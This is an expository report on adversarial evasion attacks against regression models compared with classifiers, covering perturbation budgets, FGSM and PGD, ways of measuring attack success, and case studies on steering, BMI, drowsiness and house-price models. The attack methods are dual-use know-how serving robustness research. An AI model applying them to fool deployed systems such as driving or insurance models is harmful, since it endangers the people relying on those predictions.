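# Adversarial attacks on regression models and how they differ from attacks on classifiers

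## Regression models, classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack on a regression model is a small, deliberate change to the model's input that makes the number it outputs badly wrong. Research on such attacks grew out of work on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The algorithms carry over almost unchanged, but most of the definitions do not, because regression models lack the boundaries between classes that attacks on classifiers cross.

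### Two kinds of prediction

In supervised learning, a training algorithm adjusts a model until the model's answers come close to the correct answers supplied with the training examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguishes the two main tasks by their outputs, which are discrete classes in classification and continuous values in regression.

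A regression model can predict a house's price from facts such as its size and its distance from the nearest station. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of two houses that differ only in location. The one 1 km from a station is valued at £500,000, and the one 4 km away at considerably less. A linear model, the simplest kind, predicts a weighted sum of the inputs, f(x) = w·x, where w holds one coefficient per input. Training usually picks the coefficients that minimise the average squared error, (f(x) − y)², over the examples, where y is the true value. If a house sold for 500 (in thousands of pounds) and the model predicted 480, the squared error is 400, and doubling the error to 40 would quadruple the squared error to 1,600.

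A spam filter is a classifier that assigns each email to one of two classes. A typical classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) define a classifier this way in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*. The decision margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1.

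A classifier also computes continuous scores, which vary gradually with the input; only the final label changes abruptly. An algorithm designed to alter those scores can therefore also alter a regression model's output, such as a predicted price.

### Perturbations and budgets

The owner of the far house has a motive to understate its distance from the station. As Benfield and colleagues observe, an owner with no limit on the misstatement would place the house next to the station, and the surveyor would notice. A modest understatement might go unnoticed, so attacks are given a size limit. The attacker replaces the input x with x + δ, where δ is the adversarial perturbation and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers.

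Three norms do most of the work. Suppose a model has three inputs and the attacker changes them by δ = (1, −2, 2).

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 2.

An ℓ∞ budget lets every input move by ε at once. An ℓ1 budget forces the attacker to share out a fixed total.

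For images, there are decent arguments for a particular budget. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. House data has no comparable basis for a budget, because distance and floor area have no common scale until someone picks one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of security classifiers, argues that researchers rarely check whether budgets designed for images make sense for tabular data. Instead of using a norm, Benfield and colleagues require the cosine of the angle between the true and the falsified record to stay above a threshold. Oddly, this allows an attacker to multiply every feature of a house by ten, because doing so leaves the angle unchanged.

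*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacking self-driving software, shows how small perturbations can affect a classifier and a regression model. One faint perturbation changed an image classifier's prediction from Labrador retriever, at 41.82% confidence, to Saluki, at 27.46%. Another changed a driving model's predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°.

Calling such an output wrong assumes that the correct answer has not changed. That is true for the dishonest homeowner, whose house is still the same, but it is less certain in other cases. Nguyen and Raff (2018) make this assumption for simplicity in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, but acknowledge that it is not strictly true, because a real change in the inputs may slightly change the real value. Prices and temperatures can shift in this way, whereas a dog in a photograph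 is still the same breed after a few pixels change.

### Gradient, Jacobian and dual norm

To spend a budget well, an attacker needs to know which inputs matter. The gradient of f at x is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input increases:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. In a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient vector w, and the approximation is exact. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the coefficients while the data stay fixed. An attack on a trained model holds the coefficients fixed and differentiates with respect to the input.

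Some regression models return several numbers, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Each output has its own gradient, and these gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix J(x), whose entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The approximation becomes f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

The dual norm answers a narrower question: how far can a linear function move when its input moves by one unit? Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write it as

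‖w‖∗ = sup |w·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Take w = (2, −3, 6). If the unit is an ℓ∞ unit, the attacker moves every input by one, each in the direction that its coefficient's sign dictates, and the output moves by 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. That is the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ2 unit the best move runs parallel to w and gains √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, the ℓ2 norm of w. Under an ℓ1 unit the attacker puts everything on the third input and gains 6, the ℓ∞ norm. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals and ℓ2 is its own. In general the dual of ℓp is ℓq with q = p/(p − 1). A budget of ε multiplies each of these gains by ε. (Condition numbers and Lipschitz constants extend the same idea to nonlinear functions.)

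Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why tiny perturbations do so much damage. If a linear function has n inputs and its coefficients have average size m, an ℓ∞ budget of ε, which lets each input change by up to ε, can move the output by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, an average coefficient size of 0.5 and a budget of 0.01, the output can move by 5. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. They were writing about classifiers, but the quantity they analyzed, w·x, is also the output of a linear regression.

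### Two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here L is the loss, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Each input value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other step within an ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. For logistic regression, which is a classifier despite its name, the method finds the true worst case. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

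Nothing in the rule needs classes. Put squared error in place of cross-entropy and the gradient becomes

∇ₓ(f(x) − y)² = 2(f(x) − y) ∇ₓf(x)

The factor in front means the attack pushes a prediction further in the direction of its existing error. Suppose the linear model with w = (2, −3, 6) already predicts too high, and ε = 0.1. FGSM chooses δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the prediction rises by 1.1, which is ε times the dual norm of w. When the prediction is exactly right, the factor is zero, so FGSM does nothing, even if the model is fragile.

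Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects after each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the point to the allowed region around x whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection just clips each input to within ε of its original value. Nguyen and Raff ran PGD against regression networks with ten steps of 0.025 and a budget of 0.1. Without clipping, an input could have drifted by 0.25. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved function that a single straight step would misjudge.

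PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, which also helps it avoid getting stuck where the gradient is zero. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence for image classifiers under cross-entropy, but they did not test squared error. Later work on classifiers added AutoAttack, a set of attacks that needs no hand-tuning. According to *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, it exposed inflated claims of robustness across the literature.

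FGSM and PGD as written are untargeted. They push the output away from the true value, whereas a targeted attack pushes it towards a chosen value. In Benfield and colleagues' example, the homeowner has a target price z = y + ν, a little above the true value y, and minimises (f(x) − z)². In code, this means replacing y with z and reversing the sign of the step. Zhang and colleagues use a looser target, where the attacker specifies only whether the output should go up or down.

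### What the attacker knows

Computing ∇ₓL requires access to the model's internals. An attacker with this access is working in the white-box setting, which NIST defines as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST studies the setting because it tests a system against the worst case.

In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker might know a network's architecture but not its weights.

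An attacker without access to a model's internals can still attack it, but more slowly. One method is to change an input slightly, query the model again and estimate the gradient from the difference in outputs. Another is to build a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods and use the resulting input against the real target. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Black-box attacks are hardest against a classifier that returns only the winning class, because most small changes to the input then leave the output unchanged. A regression model is easier to attack this way because it returns a continuous number, which usually shows the effect of a small change unless the system rounds its output heavily.

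### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

These attacks happen after training and change only the input, not the model. Security researchers call them evasion attacks, and the rest of this report is about them. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data to damage the resulting model. Regression models are vulnerable to poisoning too, and according to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), most poisoning attacks on them aim to raise the model's mean squared error.

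From here on, "label-flipping" means an evasion attack that alters an input so that a finished classifier predicts a different class. In the literature on poisoning, the same term means corrupting the training labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who changes the labels of selected training examples to wrong classes and leaves the inputs untouched. The damage depends heavily on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), poisoning at a rate of 20% on a dataset of handwritten digits reduced logistic regression's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

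### Why regression came later

Evasion research began with classifiers and long focused on them. NIST dates the earliest known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by attacks on linear spam filters in 2004 and on image-recognition networks in 2013. NIST still defines evasion attacks in terms of changing a sample's classification, although the same document lists regression among the common techniques. In 2018, Nguyen and Raff found "surprisingly little work" on regression, and Balda and colleagues also described the topic as not yet widely explored.

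In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) write that research still concentrates on classification. They think the most likely reason is that regression lacks clear decision boundaries, which makes it harder to define an attack and to judge whether it worked. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Early applications probably mattered too, because the first obvious adversaries were spammers and malware authors, who were trying to get past classifiers.

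*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) examines models that rate the emotions in a piece of music on numerical scales. Because earlier attacks on music software had mostly targeted classifiers, the researchers had to reformulate an iterative version of FGSM before they could test these models.

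## What counts as a successful attack when there is no class to change

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted class. A regression model's output changes under almost any perturbation, so researchers have to decide how large the change must be, in which direction, and compared with what. Their definitions differ, so the same attack on the same model can look severe under one and trivial under another.

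### The margin

A classifier's output stays the same until a perturbation uses up the decision margin. Balda and colleagues worked out how large the perturbation has to be. Let L(x) be the decision margin at x. A small perturbation δ changes the margin to roughly L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ, and the attacker has to bring this down to zero. With a budget of ε, the attacker can take away at most ε‖∇L(x)‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. To first order, then, the class can change only if

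ε ≥ L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖∗

The right-hand side is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, exactly for linear scores and approximately for neural networks. Balda and colleagues suggest averaging it over a test set to measure a classifier's robustness. The numerator is undefined for a regression model because there is no class to change.

If a linear model predicts a price with coefficients w = (3, −2, 1), an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can raise or lower the prediction by 0.6, whatever the input. This shift is the budget times the dual norm of w, which is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. It is proportional to the budget, so any nonzero budget has some effect.

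The same function can serve as a classifier, with one class above 0 and the other below. Changing the class of an input that scores 0.3 takes a budget of 0.05, while an input that scores 5 needs a budget of 0.83. At a budget of 0.1, only inputs that score within 0.6 of zero can change class, so the classifier's accuracy barely drops if few inputs lie in that range.

A large change in a classifier's score may also move the input away from the decision boundary. Pushing the score from 5 to 5.6, for example, uses the whole perturbation budget and leaves the class unchanged. This is why Balda and colleagues say that maximising the change in output is enough for an attack on a regression model but not for one on a classifier.

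A regression output does not always change when the input does. In the example, the perturbation (0.02, 0.03, 0) leaves the output unchanged because its two effects cancel. A regression tree predicts a single constant for each block of inputs, so its output, like a classifier's, changes only when the input crosses a threshold. But a useful regression model has to respond to its inputs. Nguyen and Raff pointed out in 2018 that the robustness proofs then available for classifiers relied on predictions not changing at all under small perturbations, and they saw no obvious way to adapt these proofs to regression.

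### Largest error and tolerated error

The simplest definition is based on the most damage an attack can do, with no threshold for success. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) defines an adversarial example as the point within the budget whose output deviates the most, on the grounds that regression has no natural margin. Every attack then succeeds to some degree, and the damage has no upper limit, whereas a classifier can do no worse than misclassify everything. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack on an undefended regression model for the Wine dataset raised the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) from 0.75 to over 15. With the best defence, it rose only from 0.79 to 0.96.

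A large error is not always harmful, so many researchers set a tolerance τ and count an attack as successful when it moves the output by more than τ. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) set τ at 0.3 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. They chose 0.3 because a deviation of that size could push a car well off its path over time, and because the success rates of all five of their attacks began to fall at that point. The first is a good reason for a threshold, but the second is weaker because the attacks' success rates don't show how much deviation a driver can survive.

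An attack's success rate on a regression model means little without the tolerance, which is how much the output must change for the attack to count as successful. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks on a driving model at four tolerances. Their own attack succeeded on 96.3% of images when the tolerance was a steering change of 3.5°, and on 45.4% when it was 28°. The ranking of attacks also depended on the tolerance. Perturbation Attack had a higher success rate than DeepBillboard at 3.5° (86.2% versus 83.3%) but a lower one at 28° (15.1% versus 34.3%).

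A tolerance also gives a regression model a margin like a classifier's. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a method by Hammoudeh and Lowd that turns regression into classification by checking whether a prediction stays between a lower and an upper bound. The model's overall robustness is the lower of its robustness at the two bounds.

Suppose the linear model above predicts 2.3, the true value is 2 and the tolerance is 0.5 either way, so the acceptable band runs from 1.5 to 2.5. The prediction is 0.2 below the top of the band and 0.8 above the bottom. Dividing these distances by the dual norm of 6 shows that an attacker needs a budget of 0.033 to push the prediction above the band and 0.133 to push it below. The upward attack needs less because the model's existing error uses up part of the margin on that side. If the band is instead centred on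 the model's own prediction, both distances are 0.5 and the attacker needs 0.083 in either direction. In both cases someone chooses the width of the band, whereas a classifier's margins result from its training.

### Errors in a chosen direction

Many attackers care which way the prediction moves. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that make predictions from brain signals recorded through the scalp. Some models estimated the drowsiness of 15 people in a driving experiment, and others predicted the reaction times of 17 people. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the model's output by at least 0.2. Before the attack, the drowsiness models' average output was between about 0.24 and 0.38.

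Meng and colleagues tried two attacks, including an iterative version of FGSM, on a linear model and a small neural network. Both attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, even when the model had been trained on other people's brain signals. Random noise of about the same size never succeeded, which shows that the models were not simply fragile to any disturbance.

Their main worry was a falsely low drowsiness estimate, which could leave a tired driver on the road, but the experiments pushed the estimates up. In a linear model, reversing an input change that raises the estimate lowers it by the same amount. This need not hold for a neural network, so it is less certain that an attack could lower the estimates than the near-perfect success rates suggest.

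When an attack is meant to push a model's output in a particular direction, the measure of success must keep the sign of the error. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with the goal of steering a car to the right. On one real-world video, the attack DeepManeuver moved the steering an average of 4.16° to the left, while their own attack moved it an average of 0.74° to the right. By size alone, DeepManeuver's result would look stronger, even though it was in the wrong direction.

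Keeping the sign can also mislead. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) compared ways of scoring attacks over a whole drive. On a straight road, the sum of the steering angles under a successful attack rose and then fell sharply, because left and right turns cancelled out. The total looked much like that of a normal drive, even though the car had left its path. Adding up the absolute differences in steering solved the problem. A signed measure is suitable if the attacker wants the car to go right, but an absolute measure is better if any departure from the road counts as success.

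### Chosen values, and the game with the learner

An attacker may instead want the output to land on a particular value or in a particular range. Levin, Meng and colleagues, in *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index*, imagine an insurer that estimates clients' body mass index (BMI) from photographs of their faces. A client might want to look healthier, and someone else might want to sabotage the client's application. The attack looks for a small perturbation δ such that

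L ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ U

where L and U are here the ends of the target range. Levin and colleagues used 18.7 to 24.9 for a healthy weight and 30 to 40 for obesity. Their algorithm pulls the prediction towards the middle of the range and stops as soon as it gets inside, which keeps the perturbation small.

As a result, most predictions ended up just inside the nearest edge. The further a person's original prediction was from the range, the larger the perturbation had to be, but no pixel changed by more than about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers occasionally shifted a prediction unexpectedly far, as with one face whose predicted BMI went from 31.5 to 18.8, near the far edge. Three of the eight faces shown in the paper were already in the healthy range and needed no change, so a fair success rate for this kind of attack has to exclude such cases.

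A range makes sense here because the insurer uses categories. The model outputs a number, but the decision that follows depends on a few thresholds, so the attacker has boundaries to cross, as with a classifier.

In Benfield and colleagues' housing example, the attacker aims for a single price z above the true value y. This is a slightly odd goal for a seller, because the squared distance (f(x) − z)² penalises a valuation above z as much as one equally far below it, but it fits someone who wants a higher price without arousing suspicion.

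It also means that the attacker and the model's owner are not exact opposites, as they would be if the attacker simply wanted the largest error. Benfield and colleagues model them as players in a leader-follower game. The surveyor moves first and chooses the coefficients w. The homeowners see w and falsify their records X to bring the predictions close to their targets. A sensible surveyor anticipates this and solves

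min over w of max over X in S(w) of F(w, X)

Here S(w) is the set of falsified records that serve the homeowners best. F is the surveyor's squared error against the true prices, averaged over the honest records and over the falsified ones. Several falsifications may serve the homeowners equally well, so the surveyor takes the maximum of F over S(w) to prepare for the most damaging one.

Benfield and colleagues tested the idea on data for 414 houses and 4,898 wines, with attackers who altered a tenth of the test records and aimed for predictions two standard deviations above the true values. Their game-based training reduced the error compared with ordinary linear regression. It worked best when the training included one falsified record for the wines and two for the houses. With more falsified records, the error eventually returned to about the level of ordinary regression. They attribute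 this to overestimating the attacker.

However, the game as written has a problem, because the limit on the angle still lets the homeowners rescale a record freely. If a linear model gives the original record a positive price, some multiple of that record produces exactly z. The falsified record then adds (z − y)² to the surveyor's loss regardless of w, so the surveyor has no reason to prefer one set of coefficients to another. The improvement probably comes from the solver, which adjusts w while holding the falsified records fixed. This is close to ordinary training on falsified records with their true prices attached.

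### What to compare the attacked prediction with

Every definition so far needs a reference point. The true function, f*, gives the correct answer at any input. Suppose the correct answer at x is 10 and a model predicts 9. An attacker then changes the input to x′, which changes the prediction to 11 and the correct answer to 10.5.

| Reference point | Its value | Distance from the attacked prediction of 11 |
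|---|---|---|
| The model's clean prediction, f(x) | 9 | 2 |
| The true value at the original input, y | 10 | 1 |
| The true function at the altered input, f*(x′) | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The model's prediction was off by 1 before the attack. The attack moved it by 2, so the damage is 2 if measured from the clean prediction. The error relative to the original true value is still 1, but in the opposite direction. The model has become more accurate relative to the true function's value at the perturbed input.

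The same choice exists for classifiers, where *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls the three versions prediction change, corrupted instance and error region. It matters less for classifiers because all three versions agree if the classifier was right about the original image and the altered image still shows the same thing. A regression model is almost never exactly right, so the three versions nearly always give different numbers. The distances from the prediction on the altered input to f(x) and to y differ by at most the size of the residual, so choosing between them makes little difference for an accurate model but can matter for one whose usual errors are as large as the tolerance.

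Researchers often measure an attack's effect from the clean prediction, partly because it is always available. Balda and colleagues attacked a model that adds colour to grey photographs, where the true colours are generally unknown, so they assumed the model's own output was roughly right. Deng and colleagues also measured from the clean prediction, as did Zhang and colleagues, but Nguyen and Raff used the true value.

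Meng and colleagues defined the goal as pushing the output at least 0.2 above the true value, but they counted an attack as successful if the output rose 0.2 above the clean prediction. If the true drowsiness is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.3, an attack that raises the output to 0.5 counts as a success even though it makes the prediction exactly right. Something like this must have happened fairly often. In one test, the attack raised the average output by 0.20, but the root-mean-square error rose by only 0.10, from 0.136 to 0.237, because some of the estimates had been too low before the attack.

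### When the true answer should move

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the true answer at an altered input is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has labelled that input. Most researchers therefore assume that the true answer stays the same. This is reasonable when the attacker falsifies a record or alters a camera image. But a new station near a house raises the house's true value, so the model's valuation should rise too.

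Assuming that the true answer stays fixed can overstate the damage considerably. Take the linear model with w = (3, −2, 1) again, and suppose the true coefficients are w* = (3, −2, 0.5), so the model gives the third input too much weight. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the prediction by 0.6. If the true answer is fixed, all of that counts as damage. If the true answer moves with the input, the error changes by (w − w*)·δ, which is at most 0.05, so the assumption overstates the damage by a factor of twelve. Even if w* were equal to w, making the model perfect, the assumption would still give an error of 0.6.

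An evaluation that holds the true answer fixed can miss damage. Suppose the model ignores the third input, with w = (3, −2, 0), while the true coefficients are (3, −2, 1). Raising the third input by 0.1 raises the correct answer by 0.1 but leaves the prediction unchanged, so the evaluation would show no change in error.

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) study this distinction for linear classifiers. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's predicted class but leaves the true score unchanged. Such a perturbation must be orthogonal to w*. The condition for success then uses the minimum of ‖w − νw*‖∗ over all real ν instead of the dual norm of w. With the coefficients above, that minimum is 0.5, while the dual norm is 6, so an attacker limited to consistent perturbations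 needs twelve times the budget to flip the same input.

For a classifier, keeping the true score constant is stricter than necessary, since the score can change a lot without changing the correct class. For a regression model, the condition is natural because the score is the answer. Vilucchio and colleagues show that even under this condition, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches one for a typical linear classifier with many inputs, unless the model matches the true coefficients perfectly.

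Nguyen and Raff propose a way to allow for legitimate changes. Ideally, they argue, a model should face no penalty when

|f(x) − f(x + δ)| ≤ |f*(x) − f*(x + δ)|

The rule allows a model's output to change by as much as the true answer does. Since the true function f* is unknown, they estimate the change in the true answer from the difference between the true values of a training example and its nearest neighbour. The rule compares only the sizes of the changes, so it would allow a model's output to rise by 1 when the true answer falls by 1. They use the rule only in training, not when they measure the damage from attacks.

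*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) defines failure in a way that allows the true value to change when the input does. It surrounds each example with a region of altered inputs and, where appropriate, altered true values. The model predicts a band instead of a single number, and it fails if any point in the region falls outside the band. Someone still has to specify how much the true value can change.

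### Steering as classes and as angles

In an early study, *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) attacked both regression and classification models for the same steering task. They used 33,608 dashboard images from a competition run by the online school Udacity, each labelled with a steering angle. The regression models predicted the angle, while the classifiers predicted left, straight or right, with boundaries at 3.75° on either side of zero. About 70% of the images counted as straight.

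They attacked two classifiers, with accuracies of 90% and 86%, targeting both wrong classes for each of 300 images. The attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers, searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that produces the chosen class. With no limit on perturbation size, it always succeeded. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.82 was enough for every image on the simpler network, Epoch, while the larger network required up to 121. Spread over a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, a perturbation of 121 is a visible change, averaging about half the brightness range.

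For regression, they changed the attack to maximise the squared error while keeping the perturbation small:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ − c·(f(x + δ) − y)²

where c sets the balance between the two aims. They attacked 100 images, using only the Epoch network. The results varied widely between images.

| Percentile of images | Squared error after the attack, as a multiple of before | Size of perturbation (ℓ2) |
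|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.19 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 2.43 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 20.88 | 0.57 |

In the worst case the squared error grew 69-fold, so the error itself grew about eightfold. Ratios like this can make a small error look large. The largest squared error after an attack was 0.014, which corresponds to about 3° because the dataset divides angles by 25. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the model's average squared error as 0.03 but the largest before an attack as 0.002, which can't both describe the same images. A caption also gives a squared error of 0.05 for an image whose predicted angle was initially off by about 1° and moved by 2°. The resulting error could be at most about 3°, which is a squared error of 0.014.

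That image shows how much the definition of success matters. The attack changed the predicted angle from −4.25° to −2.25°, which turns a left into a straight under the study's own boundaries. A change from −15° to −6° would be over four times as large but would still count as left. Cross-entropy also gives a steering model the same penalty for a wrong class however far off the angle is, as *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) points out.

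The study shows that similar perturbations can defeat a classifier on every image and leave a regression model with errors of a few degrees. It does not settle which type of model is more fragile, because the classification attack ran until it succeeded, while the regression attack balanced a larger error against a smaller perturbation. The two attacks also used different numbers of images and had no common budget.

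Later researchers do not seem to have repeated the comparison on shared data. Deng and colleagues used Udacity images but attacked only regression models. They left out the Carlini-Wagner attack because they believed it depended on decision boundaries and could not be adapted to regression, although Chernikova and colleagues and Meng and colleagues had each adapted it the year before. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* covers both regression and classification but uses different datasets for each.

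## How the worst perturbation of a continuous output is found

If damage means moving the output as far as possible, the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For a neural network this function can have many peaks, and no efficient method is sure to find the highest. Attackers usually replace the model with its linear approximation, f(x) + Jδ, where J is short for the Jacobian J(x). The clean prediction then cancels, which leaves

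maximise ‖Jδ‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

To first order, the largest change that a perturbation of norm at most ε can cause in a vector of outputs is ε times the operator norm of the Jacobian J, which is the largest value of ‖Ju‖ over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The operator norm extends the dual norm from one output to several, and it depends on the norms chosen for the input and the output.

For some networks the approximation is exact over short distances. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, consider networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear until the perturbation switches a unit on or off.

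### Solutions under three budgets

Take a model with two inputs, two outputs and the Jacobian

J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]]

Raising the first input by one unit raises the first output by 3 and the second by 4. Raising the second input by one unit raises only the second output, by 5. The budget is 0.1, and the size of the change in output is its ℓ2 length.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the best direction is the top singular vector of J, the direction that J stretches most. It is also the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue (JᵀJ scales an eigenvector without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor). Here JᵀJ = [[25, 20], [20, 25]], which has eigenvalue 45 in the direction (1, 1) and 5 in the direction (1, −1). So the attacker raises both inputs by 0.071, and the output moves by 0.1 × √45 ≈ 0.67. Raising one input and lowering the other by 0.071 would move the output by only 0.22, because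 their effects on the second output nearly cancel.

A perturbation of length 0.1 in a random direction gives a root-mean-square change of 0.50. For a perturbation of length ε, the general formula is ε√(S/n), where S is the sum of the squared entries of J and n is the number of inputs. In this two-input example, the attack changes the output only a third more than random noise does. The gap can be far wider in larger models. With 10,000 inputs and one output, the worst perturbation moves the output 100 times as far as a typical random one of the same length.

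Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker moves the output furthest by changing only the input whose column of J is longest. Splitting the change across inputs averages their columns, and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. Both columns have length 5 here, so a change of 0.1 in either input moves the output by 0.50.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets each input move by up to 0.1. Because ‖Jδ‖ is a convex function, it reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, where every input moves by the full amount. The corner (0.1, 0.1) changes the outputs by 0.3 and 0.9, a distance of 0.95, while the corner (0.1, −0.1) gives only 0.32. The other two corners have the opposite signs and give the same distances. The ℓ∞ figure is the highest of the three partly because the ℓ∞ budget allows larger perturbations, with an ℓ2 length of 0.14 at the corners.

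Roth and colleagues give rules for computing the operator norm for nine pairs of norms. The table applies these rules to the example, with "sum" meaning the sum of absolute values.

| Input budget of 0.1 | Output in ℓ1 | Output in ℓ2 | Output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest column sum: 0.70 | Longest column: 0.50 | Largest entry: 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard in general: 0.86 | Top singular value: 0.67 | Longest row: 0.64 |
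| ℓ∞ | NP-hard in general: 1.20 | NP-hard in general: 0.95 | Largest row sum: 0.90 |

### Why ℓ∞ budgets are hard

No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. A box with two inputs has four corners, but one with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰. With a single output, the signs of the coefficients identify the best corner at once, however many corners there are. With several outputs, a change that raises one output may cancel progress on another, so the best sign for each input depends on the signs of all the others.

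Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, give a short proof that finding the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is NP-hard, using the NP-hard max-cut problem. Max-cut asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Their matrix has a column for each point and a row for each link, with 1 and −1 in the columns for the link's two ends. The input is +1 for points in one group and −1 for points in the other. A link between the groups then produces an output of 2 or −2, and a link within a group produces 0, so the output's ℓ2 length is twice the square root of the number of links between the groups. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three links can run between groups, so the maximum length is 2√2. A method that always found the worst ℓ∞ perturbation would therefore also solve max-cut.

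Classifiers avoid this difficulty because the gap between two classes' scores is a single number. The first-order problem therefore has a simple solution under every ℓp budget, and the attacker can solve it once for each rival class. To first order, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is easier to find for a classifier with a thousand classes than for a regression model with a thousand outputs.

*Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) shows that even approximating the ℓ∞-to-ℓ2 norm within a factor smaller than √(π/2), or about 1.25, is NP-hard. Known polynomial-time methods achieve that factor, so an attacker can count on reaching about 80% of the linear maximum, which is usually enough. The hardness matters more to someone trying to prove that a model is safe, because an attack only gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

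These approximations rely on semidefinite programming, and Balda and colleagues say its running time grows as the sixth power of the number of inputs. They propose a fast greedy method instead, which sorts the inputs by the length of their columns, then fixes the signs one at a time, choosing whichever sign makes the running total longer.

The greedy method finds the right corner in the two-input example, but it can fail with three inputs. Suppose the columns are (6, 0), (1, 5) and (2, −4). The method raises the first two inputs, since their columns are less than 90° apart, and reaches (7, 5). Lowering the third then gives (5, 9), which has length 10.3. The best choice is to lower the second input and raise the other two, which gives (7, −9), of length 11.4.

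### Attacks without the full Jacobian

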